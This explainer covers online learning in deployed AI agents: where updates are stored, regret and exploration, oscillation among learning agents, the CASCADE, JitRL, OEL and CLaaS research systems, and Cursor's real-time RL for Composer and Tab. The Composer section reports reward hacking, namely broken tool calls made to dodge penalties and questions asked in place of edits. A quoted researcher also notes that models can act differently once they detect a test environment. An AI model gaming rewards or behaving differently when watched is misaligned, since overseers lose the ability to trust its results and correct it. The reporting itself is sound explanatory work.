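# Automatic online learning in deployed multi-agent AI systems, and why high-stakes applications often avoid it

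## What it means for deployed agents to learn

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in information about a task, chooses what to do and does it, for instance by sending a message, searching a database or booking a lorry. Many recent agents run on a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. An agent is deployed once an organisation puts it to real use, where its mistakes affect people. Some deployed agents keep changing through online learning, which means they learn from data as it arrives during use, so that earlier outcomes change later behaviour. Online learning can improve a system without anyone rewriting it, but it can also make the system worse before anyone notices. Teams that serve refugees, patients and other people with little margin for error often keep their systems fixed between reviewed releases instead, which has its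 own drawbacks.

An aid agency might run three agents in a region where many displaced families have just arrived. One answers questions by text message, such as where to register and which papers to bring. Another sorts incoming cases by urgency and passes each to a caseworker. The third decides which depot each supply lorry loads from. They form a multi-agent system, meaning that their actions or outputs affect one another. If the answering agent gives out the wrong address for the registration office, the sorting agent soon has many missed appointments to sort.

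The agents in such a system often work for one owner. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a service in which a lead agent splits a job into pieces and gives each piece to a specialist agent with its own model, instructions and tools. But agents can affect one another without sharing an owner or a goal. If a second agency's routing agent sends lorries to the same two depots, it is part of the system too, even if the two agencies have never been in contact.

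### Where an update is kept

A deployed agent learns when it makes a persistent update, which is a change that happens during deployment and still affects the agent's behaviour after the task that caused it has ended. Suppose a mother tells the answering agent that the registration office has moved. The agent can use this information for the rest of that conversation, but it has learned the new location only if it can also tell the next family. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and Arike define a "continual learner", a common term for such an agent, as one that makes persistent updates.

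The update has to sit somewhere. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, write the state of an agent at step *t* as

$$A_t = (\text{weights}_t,\ \text{memory}_t,\ \text{tools}_t,\ \text{workflow}_t)$$

with Greek and script letters in place of the words. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) divides the field in the same four ways.

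Weights are the numbers inside the model that determine how it turns an input into an output. If the new address went into the weights, the agent would produce it without looking anything up. But weights are the hardest place to make a small change safely, because new training tends to overwrite what the model already learned, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives a second reason for developers to freeze the weights at release. If every piece of user feedback altered them, malicious users could teach the model racism, and even well-meaning users would gradually wear away its original training. Researchers are working on ways to avoid the forgetting. In October 2026, two researchers at Google published a "sleep" method, which Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes as a scheduled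 offline phase that moves recent information into fresh weights.

Memory is much easier to change than a model's weights. The system saves notes and later loads some of them into the model's context, the text available to it when it writes a reply. A chatbot that appears to remember a user is normally reading such notes, and its weights have not changed. People can read the notes and delete them. The notes can also be wrong, and a wrong note keeps causing problems. In an Anthropic experiment from November 2026, an agent playing the video game *Pokémon Red* saved the wrong location for a building it needed, and got lost. After a review of the original session logs corrected the note, the agent reached the next city, but a run that kept the error went back and forth and never arrived, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*. In the same research, the model Claude Opus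 5.5 scored 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it on a test of answering questions from a database.

Tools and skills determine what an agent can do and how it does it. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a lookup of depot stock. A skill is a saved procedure. After a run of successful cases, the sorting agent might write a routine for families with infants and follow it from then on. Finally, workflow covers the order of the work and the routing between agents, including which agent sees a case first and when a person has to approve something. Changing the workflow can alter what the whole system does even if every agent behaves exactly as before.

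The choice of place matters because the same sentence has different effects depending on where it is stored. In memory, "the northern office is quick with medical cases" is one fact among many, which the agent may or may not use. In a skill, it becomes a step to follow. In the workflow, it sends every medical case north, including the kinds that the northern office was never quick with. Chen and colleagues trace a similar path for a user's remark about preferring the fastest option even at a higher price, and conclude that legitimate information can become unsafe when reuse gives it more authority or a wider scope than it had at the start.

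They also break updating into steps. The agent works on a task and leaves a record, and then feedback arrives. A proposal mechanism turns the record and the feedback into candidate updates. A selection rule picks one of them, or none, based on how useful each is estimated to be and whether the system has authority to make it. The system then commits the choice, and $A_t$ becomes $A_{t+1}$. An agent that turns its own experience into persistent updates in this way, without a person writing them, is a self-evolving agent.

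### Four designs, from cautious to free

Designers differ mainly in how much of that loop they automate. The most cautious choice is a frozen system, whose weights, memory, skills and workflow change only when people approve a new release. In the strictest case, the agency tests one version and keeps it, so its test results describe the system that families actually use. This matters because many methods for evaluating AI systems and keeping them to their designers' intentions assume a single static model, as Chan points out in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*. The drawback is that when the registration office moves, the agent keeps sending people to the old building.

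A system that people update in releases is slightly less fixed than a fully frozen one. Staff read the logs, notice the complaints about the address, write a correction, test the new version and publish it. The system stays frozen between releases, so the agency's staff do the learning, at their own pace.

In automatic updating behind a gate, software writes the update instead of staff, but the update takes effect only after it passes a test or a person approves it. Anthropic's *Dreams*, a page of technical documentation, describes one way to do this for memory. A "dream" is a job that reads an agent's existing memory store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a second store with duplicates merged and stale entries replaced. The job never modifies the first store, so a developer can inspect the second and then either attach it to future sessions or discard it. Some researchers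 want a gate on weights as well. In November 2026, a team from the University of Illinois and five other US universities showed a model with 27 billion weights editing some of its own weights, and asked that a person approve every model produced this way, as The Rio Times reported in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

Without a gate, an update takes effect as soon as the system writes it. The next family gets the new address within minutes, even if the mother was mistaken or somebody was lying.

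Most products mix these designs. In Anthropic's service, the developer can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes first. In both cases the agents also write to their memory stores as they work, and that review does not cover those notes. Permissions can differ by store. Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents* describes organisation-wide stores that agents can only read and user-specific stores that they can also write to, with a log of every change and a way to restore earlier versions. Consumer products restrict memory by subject. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reported that Claude's memory is on by default but leaves out topics such as health and religion unless the user opts in. Even then, it does not save a user's immigration status. The aid agency could reasonably freeze the weights, change the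 workflow only in releases, review changes to shared memory before they take effect, and let agents take notes freely on each family's own case.

### What it costs to find out

An agent that learns from outcomes sees only the outcomes of what it tries. When the sorting agent uses one procedure for a family, it finds out whether that procedure worked, but not how the alternative would have done. So it has to explore, which means trying an option that may be worse in order to learn how good it is. Exploration competes with exploitation, which means using whatever looks best so far. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), whose title refers to a gambler choosing among slot machines, gives medical trials as the original application, where doctors wanted useful data with as little harm to patients as possible.

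Regret puts a number on the price. It is the total outcome lost, compared with having chosen the best option from the start:

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of people served, $\mu^*$ is the success rate of the best procedure, and $\mu(a_t)$ is the success rate of the procedure that person $t$ received.

Suppose the agency has 1,000 people to serve and two procedures for getting a family registered. One succeeds for 60% of people and the other for 70%, but the agency does not know which is which. The simplest plan is to try each procedure on 100 people and then use the apparent winner for the remaining 800. Of the 100 people who receive the worse procedure in the trial, 60 succeed on average, 10 fewer than if they had received the better one.

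Luck can also pick the wrong winner. With 100 people on each side, the gap between the two observed success rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/100 + 0.7 \times 0.3/100}$, or about 6.7 percentage points, around a true gap of 10. The worse procedure therefore comes out ahead about 7% of the time. When it does, the agency loses 80 successes over the remaining 800 people, and 7% of 80 adds a little over 5 to the expected loss. Learning costs about 15 successes in all. Shorter and longer trials both do worse:

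| People tried on each procedure | Successes lost in the trial | Chance of picking the wrong winner | Expected further loss | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 25% | 24 | about 26 |
| 100 | 10 | 7% | 5 | about 15 |
| 250 | 25 | 1% | under 1 | about 25 |

Whether the trial was worth losing 15 successes depends on which procedure the agency was already using. Keeping the worse one for all 1,000 people would have lost 100 successes, while keeping the better one would have lost none, in which case the trial lost 15 for no gain. On these figures, the trial is worth running if the agency thinks there is more than about a 15% chance that its present procedure is the worse one.

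An adaptive method improves on a fixed trial by alternating between the procedures and dropping one as soon as the data clearly show that it is worse. The textbook proves that worst-case regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ for the fixed trial and roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ for the adaptive method. With eight times as many people to serve, the first bound rises about fourfold and the second a little under threefold. Under either method the loss per person shrinks as the numbers grow, so it is greatest in a small programme, where few later clients benefit from what the agency learned by serving the early ones. The formula also gives every failure the same weight, so the agency has to decide whether a form that arrives a week late and a missed medical referral belong in the same total.

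### When the situation changes while the agent learns

All of this assumed that the two success rates stay constant. The textbook's basic model also assumes that each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution. In practice, a government may change the registration rules or a road may flood, and last month's data then no longer describe current conditions. Non-stationarity is change over time in the situation an agent is learning about, including change that comes from other agents that are learning too.

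The second kind can produce odd results, as the routing agents show. Two agencies each send a convoy every day to one of two depots, north or south. A depot takes two hours to load one convoy and four hours to load two. On Monday both convoys go north and wait, while the southern depot stands empty. Each routing agent correctly records that south would have been quicker, and switches. On Tuesday both convoys meet in the south, and on Wednesday they are back in the north. This can continue indefinitely. Each agent's data are accurate when recorded but out of date by the next morning, because the other agent's switch changes the loading times.

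The agencies can prevent this by freezing one agent or having the agents take turns updating. If one agency freezes its agent at the northern depot, the other agent moves south and stays there. If only one agent updates on Tuesday, the convoys separate at once, and neither has a reason to move again. *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing* cites a classical result by Rosenthal showing that agents switching to better options one at a time eventually reach a stable allocation in a broad class of congestion problems, though this can take extremely long in the worst case. Simultaneous updating can also be a problem when agents want to meet. In *Synergistic Traffic Assignment* (2025), travellers save by sharing a route, but two who update together can keep swapping routes for ever.

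The remaining remedy is to switch only sometimes. If each routing agent tosses a coin before moving, the convoys separate on half of the days they start together, so collisions last two days on average. In Berenbrink and colleagues' refinement for large numbers of users, each user looks at a randomly chosen resource and, if it is less busy, moves there with a probability that grows with the difference in load. With 80 lorries at one depot and 20 at the other, about 40 of the 80 would check the quieter depot and three quarters of those would move, leaving about 50 at each. If every lorry that found a quieter depot moved, the overload would swing back and forth between the depots.

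Old information makes the swings larger. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (Scherrer, Legner and colleagues, 2020) models internet traffic that can take either of two paths, with delayed information about congestion. When every sender takes the path that looks less congested, any delay produces permanent oscillation, and a longer delay produces wider swings. In the paper's worked example, the share of traffic on a path swings between about 27% and 73%. Switching with limited probability can stabilize the system, but the paper also proves that a sender who knows the others are limiting their switching gains by moving to the less congested path immediately. It proposes that network operators cap the rate of switching or charge for it. Two aid agencies have no operator above them, so they would need a shared coordinator or an agreement that both keep.

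## Research systems that learn while they are in use

Four systems published in 2026 learn from deployment without hand-written updates. CASCADE does not change the language model, but learns which past case to show it. Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning (JitRL) also keeps the weights fixed, but adjusts the model's choices as the model makes them. Online Experiential Learning (OEL) writes lessons as text and then trains them into the weights. CLaaS ("continual learning as a service") trains the weights while the model is answering requests.

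### Choosing which past case to reuse

Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, start from case-based reasoning, an old approach in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar one. Their system keeps a library of questions it has answered successfully. When a new question arrives, a search program pulls out a handful of similar cases, and a small ranking model gives each one a score:

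$$\text{score}(q,c) = \hat{r}(q,c) + \alpha\,u(q,c)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the estimated usefulness of case $c$ for question $q$, $u$ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and $\alpha$ sets how much the system explores. The language model then answers the question with the top-scoring case in its context. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a case with usefulness 0.70 and uncertainty 0.1 scores 0.71. A less familiar case with usefulness 0.65 and uncertainty 0.8 scores 0.73, so the system tries that one. This method is a contextual bandit, which means it learns from its own choices which option suits each situation.

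The only feedback is a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. This is the system's reward signal, the number that a learning system tries to raise, which is often a stand-in for what people want. After each answer, the ranking model corrects its parameters $\theta$ in proportion to its error:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,[(p_t - r_t)\,f_t + \lambda\theta_t]$$

In this rule, $p_t$ is the chance of success that the ranking model predicted, $r_t$ is the outcome, and $f_t$ is a numerical description of the question and case together. The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the last term keeps the parameters small. When an answer fails, the correction is four times as large after a prediction of 80% as after a prediction of 20%. A deeper part of the ranking model retrains at longer intervals. CASCADE also adds new cases to the library, but only from successful answers, so it learns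 to avoid a case that misled it without keeping a record of what went wrong.

Guo and colleagues split the regret into the coverage gap, which is the loss when the library has no suitable case yet, and retrieval regret, which is the loss from picking the wrong case when the library has a better one. They prove that both grow more slowly than the number of questions, so the average loss per question tends to zero. The proof assumes that similar questions have similar solutions and recur often enough, and that the model has some chance of success from the start. Progress can still be slow, because the bound on the coverage gap grows as $T^{(d-1)/d}$, where $d$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which questions differ. If $d$ is 10, ten times as many questions raise the bound about eightfold, so the bound per question falls by only about a fifth.

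The benchmark has 16 tasks, including medical diagnosis, legal charges, database queries and chores in a simulated house. CASCADE raised the average success rate by 20.9% over the same model without learning. Much of that came simply from keeping cases. On the 12 tasks that need a single answer, CASCADE averaged 66.68%, against 63.76% for a version that stored cases but did not learn how to choose among them. Learning to choose mattered more on two harder tasks:

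| Task | No learning | Case library only | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying hospital records | 20.75% | 44.02% | 55.76% |
| Multi-step questions, searching a stored copy of Wikipedia | 35.36% | 45.94% | 50.06% |
| The same questions, searching the live web | 50.63% | 53.29% | 66.51% |

CASCADE also did better on 9 of the 12 single-answer tasks than a method that trains weights by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). It needed less than 4 GB of graphics memory, while the other method needed several high-end processors.

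The definition of success varies by task, and the medication task has a low bar. The system recommends a list of drugs, and the scorer divides the number of drugs that appear on both its list and the real prescription by the number that appear on either. Any result above 0.2 is recorded as 1, a success. If the doctor prescribed ten drugs and the system names ten, of which four match, the result is 4/16, or 0.25. This counts as a success even though the system missed six of the prescribed drugs and named six that the doctor did not prescribe.

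### Shifting the odds of each action

A single 1 or 0 for a twenty-step task does not show which step was the mistake. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to rate every step once an attempt is over. For each step, the system adds up the ratings from that step to the end, giving later ones less weight. It stores this total, called the return, with the situation and the action.

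When the agent next has to act, the model proposes several actions and gives each a raw score $z$. The system looks up similar past situations and computes two averages. $\hat{V}$ is the average return over all of them, and $\hat{Q}$ is the average over those in which the agent took action $a$. The difference between them, the advantage, shifts the raw score:

$$\hat{A}(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{V}(s), \qquad z'(s,a) = z(s,a) + \beta\,\hat{A}(s,a)$$

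In one example, the agent had to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The reviews were under "Marketing", but the model initially scored that link 0.70 and the "Catalog" link 0.90. After the system used its memory, the score for "Marketing" rose to 1.40 and the score for "Catalog" fell to 0.40. If those were the only two options, the chance of clicking the right link rose from 45% to 73%.

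Li and colleagues prove that this addition is the best possible compromise between gaining advantage and staying close to the model's original probabilities. The proof takes the advantage estimates as given, but a second proof shows that they approach the true values as experience accumulates, under assumptions about the data. In practice the estimates depend on the step ratings, and Li and colleagues warn that a model that credits the wrong step will make the agent worse. The system sometimes gives an untried action an optimistic value, but otherwise sets its $\hat{Q}$ to zero, which counts against the action wherever past returns were positive. JitRL also cannot find an action that the base model never proposes.

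The main test, WebArena, uses working copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The agent tried each task five times in a row. On the fifth try, JitRL succeeded on 51.35% of tasks, compared with 36.30% for an agent that did not learn and 43.00% for the best competing method that also left the model's weights unchanged. In the text adventure *Zork 1*, it scored 69 on its fiftieth play, compared with 10 without learning. Practice on one task also helped with others, though the gain varied by site. When the agent could use only memories of different tasks, it succeeded on 48.37% of tasks on an administration site, compared with 36.96% without learning, but the gain on a site for managing code was under two percentage points.

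Shifting the scores also worked better than putting the same retrieved information into the model's context, by about four points on the administration site and three on the forum. The paper also compares JitRL with WebRL, a system that retrains the model's weights. On a held-out set of web tasks, JitRL reached 60.00% at a cost of about $290, and WebRL reached 46.06% for about $9,900. The gap partly reflects a difference between the underlying models, because JitRL ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and WebRL on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

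### Writing lessons and then training them in

Both of these systems have to retrieve from memory at every decision. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead uses text as an intermediate stage. Its method needs no score, only the text the environment returns, such as a message that a move hit a wall.

It works in rounds. The deployed model first collects records of its attempts. It then reads them one at a time and writes down general lessons, adding to a growing list. For training, the developers make two copies of the model. The teacher copy has the lessons in its context and does not change. The student copy sees the same situations without the lessons, writes its own responses, and adjusts its weights until its word-by-word probabilities match the teacher's. The training minimises

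$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the situation, $e$ the lessons, $y$ the student's response, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student ends up acting as if it had read the lessons. It then replaces the deployed model, and the next round begins. Dong and colleagues took the final version from each round without choosing among candidates, so in these experiments no gate stood between training and redeployment.

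The researchers tested the method on two small puzzle games after removing the rules from the instructions. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. A Qwen3 model (from Alibaba's open-weight family) with 4 billion weights solved 7.5% of Sokoban puzzles at first. With the lessons in its context it solved 18.2%, and after one round of training it solved 21.4% without them. Training on the raw records instead of the lessons left it at 7.8%, so most of the improvement depended on writing the lessons first.

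A model also gained more from its own lessons than from a bigger model's. On Frozen Lake, the success rate of a model with 1.7 billion weights rose from 7.3% to 31.1% after training on lessons from its own play, but only to 22.7% after training on lessons from the 4-billion-weight model. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies may be too difficult for the smaller one. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which studies agents with frozen weights, reports that stores of experience remained useful when they moved between models in either direction, so an organisation could give one agent's experience to another. The two findings are compatible, since borrowed lessons still tripled the small model's success rate.

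### Training while the system answers requests

CLaaS does not wait for a round to finish. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, run two processes side by side: one answers requests and the other trains. Every exchange goes into a replay buffer, a temporary store of recent experience, along with a reward from an automatic checker. Once the buffer holds 32 examples, the training process draws 32 at random and updates the model:

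$$\theta^{k+1} = \theta^k + \eta \sum_{i} \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\tau_i, \theta^k, r_i)$$

Each training step adjusts the weights $\theta$ slightly to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, based on each recorded exchange $\tau_i$ and its reward $r_i$. The changes go into an adapter, a small set of extra weights alongside the original ones, and the server loads the new adapter as soon as it is ready. A training step takes 5 to 10 seconds.

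Replay allows the system to learn several times from one exchange, which is useful when it cannot repeat a conversation to see what another reply would have done. But the stored replies come from earlier versions of the model, and the older they are, the less they reveal about the current one. The training formula limits the influence of replies whose probability has changed a lot since the model wrote them. That helps only up to a point, as the final success rates show for two training methods:

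| Updates for which an exchange stays in the buffer | REINFORCE++ | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 45.3% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| 25 | 43.9% | 68.4% |
| 50 | collapsed | 75.2% |

REINFORCE++ uses only the reward. In self-distillation, a slowly changing copy of the model receives the checker's written feedback and then acts as a teacher, much as in OEL.

In each of the test's 100 scenarios, a model had to follow several rules from its operator while a second model tried to get it to break them, adjusting its messages after each failure. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed the rules 27.2% of the time before any learning. The rate was 24.1% with a running record of past feedback in its context and 75.2% with the best version of CLaaS.

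Weight training beat memory easily here, while memory usually did better in CASCADE's tests. This is partly because CLaaS was compared with a weaker memory method. That method kept the most recent feedback, up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments), without selecting what was relevant, and each new scenario combined the rules in new ways. CASCADE searches for the closest case and learns which cases help. Neither paper settles whether it is better to learn through memory or weights, and the two can work together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use retained experience, and recommends studying memory and weights together.

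### One failed answer in two systems

Suppose the aid agency's answering agent tells a couple with a baby to bring their passports, and the registration office turns them away because they did not bring the baby's birth certificate. The agency reports the failure to the system straight away.

If the agent runs on CASCADE, it probably based its answer on an old case about a couple without children. The system receives a 0 for the failure, and the ranking model lowers that case's score for similar questions. The next couple with a baby may get an answer based on a different case. But the library will contain nothing about birth certificates until an answer happens to mention one and succeeds.

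With CLaaS and self-distillation, the failed answer goes into the buffer with a written explanation. The teacher copy is given the explanation, which makes it more likely to mention the certificate, and training makes the live model more likely to do the same. Once the server loads the new adapter, everyone who writes in gets the changed model, including people asking about something else. A family whose question resembles no stored case can therefore benefit from the correction, but the agent might also start asking single adults for a baby's birth certificate.

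The two systems also differ in how easily staff can undo a mistake. Staff can read CASCADE's library and delete a bad case, although the ranking model keeps whatever it learned from that case. An adapter has no entries to delete, but staff can restore an earlier version if they accept losing everything else the system has learned since then.

### Catastrophic forgetting

New training can overwrite old skills because the same weights contribute to many skills. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current examples, and nothing in the calculation protects skills that those examples do not use. After enough steps on birth certificates, the agent may be worse at sorting out medical referrals. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger. *CaLLM* (2026) adds that it is particularly severe in models already trained to follow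 instructions, and that the usual remedies have limits. For instance, methods that penalise changes to the weights fail when a model has to move from ordinary language to computer code. The CaLLM system uses separate adapters and sends each input to a suitable one.

CASCADE and JitRL avoid forgetting in the language model by never changing its weights. However, CASCADE retrains its ranking model, and the deeper part of that model uses only the most recent batch of questions, so in principle it could forget how to rank older kinds. CASCADE also never removes a case from its library, so cases can become outdated. If the registration office moves, the old address stays in the library as a success, and the ranking model has to learn from new failures to stop choosing it. Guo and colleagues list case management and forgetting among the problems they have not solved.

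OEL limits forgetting by training the student on its own responses. Dong and colleagues compared this with the more common approach of training it on the teacher's responses. Both versions improved at Frozen Lake, but the student trained on the teacher's responses got steadily worse at a general test of following instructions, while OEL's student stayed close to its original level. A likely reason is that a model's own responses are already probable under its current weights, so learning from them requires smaller changes.

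To reduce forgetting, CLaaS relies on replay, the limit in its training formula, and an adapter much smaller than the model. Fallah and colleagues divided the scenarios into five batches and measured forgetting as the drop from the model's best later score on each of the first four to its final score. Self-distillation lost 4.2 points on average, and REINFORCE++ lost 8.3. The agent that kept its feedback as text lost 8.9, so leaving the weights alone did not prevent forgetting in this test. Because all five batches contained the same kind of task, the score does not show whether the model lost unrelated abilities.

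### What the tests leave out

Song et al. (2026) argue that researchers often judge learning during use by measures, such as rising reward, that show only that a system has adapted to its stream of tasks. To show that a deployed assistant has learned something, Song et al. want evidence from its behaviour, such as whether it recalls what it learned later and still applies it when the question is worded differently. OEL and CLaaS provide some of this evidence by testing retention, and JitRL does so by testing on other tasks.

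None of the four evaluations included real users. The medical tasks in CASCADE use synthetic patients or old hospital records, and the reward comes from an answer key. Caseworkers don't have one, and people who get bad advice often just stop writing. Companies that train on the reactions of paying customers get much noisier signals. Real conversations also contain private details, and Li and colleagues warn that JitRL's memory could retain them. Choosing the settings would also be risky in a live service. Fallah and colleagues found theirs by trial and error, and the model collapsed within the first 20 to 40 scenarios when the learning rate was too high.

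The tests also give feedback almost immediately. If the answering agent advises 20 families a day and appointments are two weeks away, 280 families will have its advice before the first outcome is known. An answer that gets a family registered this month may cause trouble at a hearing next year, and by then CASCADE would have stored it as a success and reused it many times. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem. It lets a new rule guide the agent's next step immediately, but other tasks can use the rule only after it has passed checks on later events. This helps with rules that fail soon, but not with harm that appears after the checks end. The four papers' main scores also don't measure whether an agent has become less safe in other respects, which can happen even when the tasks it learns from are harmless.

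Finally, most of the tests use settings that do not change over time. Guo and colleagues shuffled the questions in nearly every task, which removes any trend, and the puzzle games keep the same rules throughout. The opponent in CLaaS adapts, but it is a single model with a fixed aim, which is much simpler than a team of agents that all learn together. CASCADE's proof assumes that success is a fixed function of the question and the answer. That assumption fails when one agent's learning changes another agent's results, as it did with the two agencies' convoys.

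## Commercial models trained on their users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained models on the reactions of real users, which none of those four evaluations did. Its coding agent, Composer, reads a programmer's files, runs commands and changes code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a cycle that could release a new version of Composer to users every five hours. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

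### A new version every five hours

The cycle begins with a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model's weights. Cursor serves it to people who use Auto, a setting that picks the model for them. Software in the editor records how they respond to Composer's work, and other programs turn those responses into rewards. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of this data. The training program then adjusts all of the model's weights, whereas CLaaS trains only a small adapter. Cursor tests the new checkpoint, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, in case the update has made it worse in some unexpected way. If the tests show no significant drop, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again. It can do this four or five times a day.

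Each update needs fresh data from the version that it is going to change. The reason is in the policy gradient, the calculation behind this kind of training, which Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, set out for an earlier Cursor model:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

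Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the situation (the state of the user's code), $a$ is an action, $R$ is the reward for it, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes that action. The left side is the direction in which to adjust the weights. The right side is an average over the actions the current model takes, so averaging over an older model's actions generally gives the wrong direction.

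Suppose one version of Composer rewrites the whole file in half of its replies. Users dislike this, and an update reduces it to one reply in ten. A second update from the old data, where rewrites still make up half of the replies, would give rewrites five times the weight they should now have. It might produce a model that hardly ever rewrites a file, even for a user who needs it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn that old data makes this kind of overshoot more likely.

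One of the two training methods in CLaaS did best when it kept reusing old exchanges, so the need for fresh data depends partly on the method. But CLaaS had only 100 scenarios to learn from, while Cursor has so many users that it can discard the previous day's data.

To see whether the cycle helped, Cursor ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. It reported these changes for Composer 1.5:

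| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, and it published them without baseline rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The gains in the first two rows are small. They may also slightly overstate the method's benefit, because part of Composer's reward came from its edits, so the first row probably measures something close to what Composer was trained to increase.

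### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor first used this approach on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit. If the model's confidence is high enough, it shows the edit, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Too many wrong suggestions distract programmers, so Cursor wanted the model to learn when to show nothing.

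Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance $p$ of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion's average reward is above zero only when $p$, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance is worth 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so the model scores best by making no suggestion in the second case. The model doesn't need to be given these probabilities. It makes suggestions with some randomness, and training reinforces whichever behavior earned more reward. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

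The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These are also Cursor's own numbers. Together they imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), if they did the same amount of coding. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, 100 old suggestions would have led to 30 acceptances and 70 rejections, and the new model would have reduced the rejections to 49 with the same number of acceptances. Tab had mostly learned to hold back suggestions that users would have rejected. The exploration this required also did little harm, since a bad suggestion takes a programmer only a moment to read.

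### Rewards without better code

Composer's reward was harder to get right, because Composer can do much more than make or withhold a suggestion. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues disclosed two cases of reward hacking, in which the model raised its reward in ways they had not intended.

In one case, Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer has to call tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first left examples with invalid calls out of the training data. Suppose a completed task scores 1 and a failed one scores −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call removes the whole example from training and so is not penalised. Training therefore kept making real attempts at hard tasks less likely, and broken calls took their place. Cursor fixed this by counting a broken call as a bad result.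 In the example, a broken call would then score −1, so a real attempt would be the better choice.

In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lower its score but a question could not. Tab similarly earned zero for showing nothing, which was the purpose of its design, but a coding agent has to write code eventually. Some of Composer's questions would have been useful, because vague requests need clarifying. But the reward had no limit beyond which more questions lowered the score, and without a correction the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it. It has not published the new formula, though even a small penalty for each question would create such a limit.

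### The case for learning from use

Cursor accepts these problems because simulations have problems too. Developers usually train a coding agent on practice tasks in a copy of a programmer's computer. The computer is fairly easy to copy, but the person using it is harder to simulate, and a model playing the user adds its own errors to the training. Federico Cassano, a Cursor researcher, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can also sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment, and that it behaves differently there than in production.

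In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes the much broader argument that current training needs both results that are easy to check and thousands of attempts from the same starting point. Patel uses this to explain why AI has been slower to learn to use ordinary websites than to write code, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Developers can get around this by building copies of popular websites, but they cannot build a copy of an election, a court case or a new business, where the result may take years and nobody can rerun the same situation.

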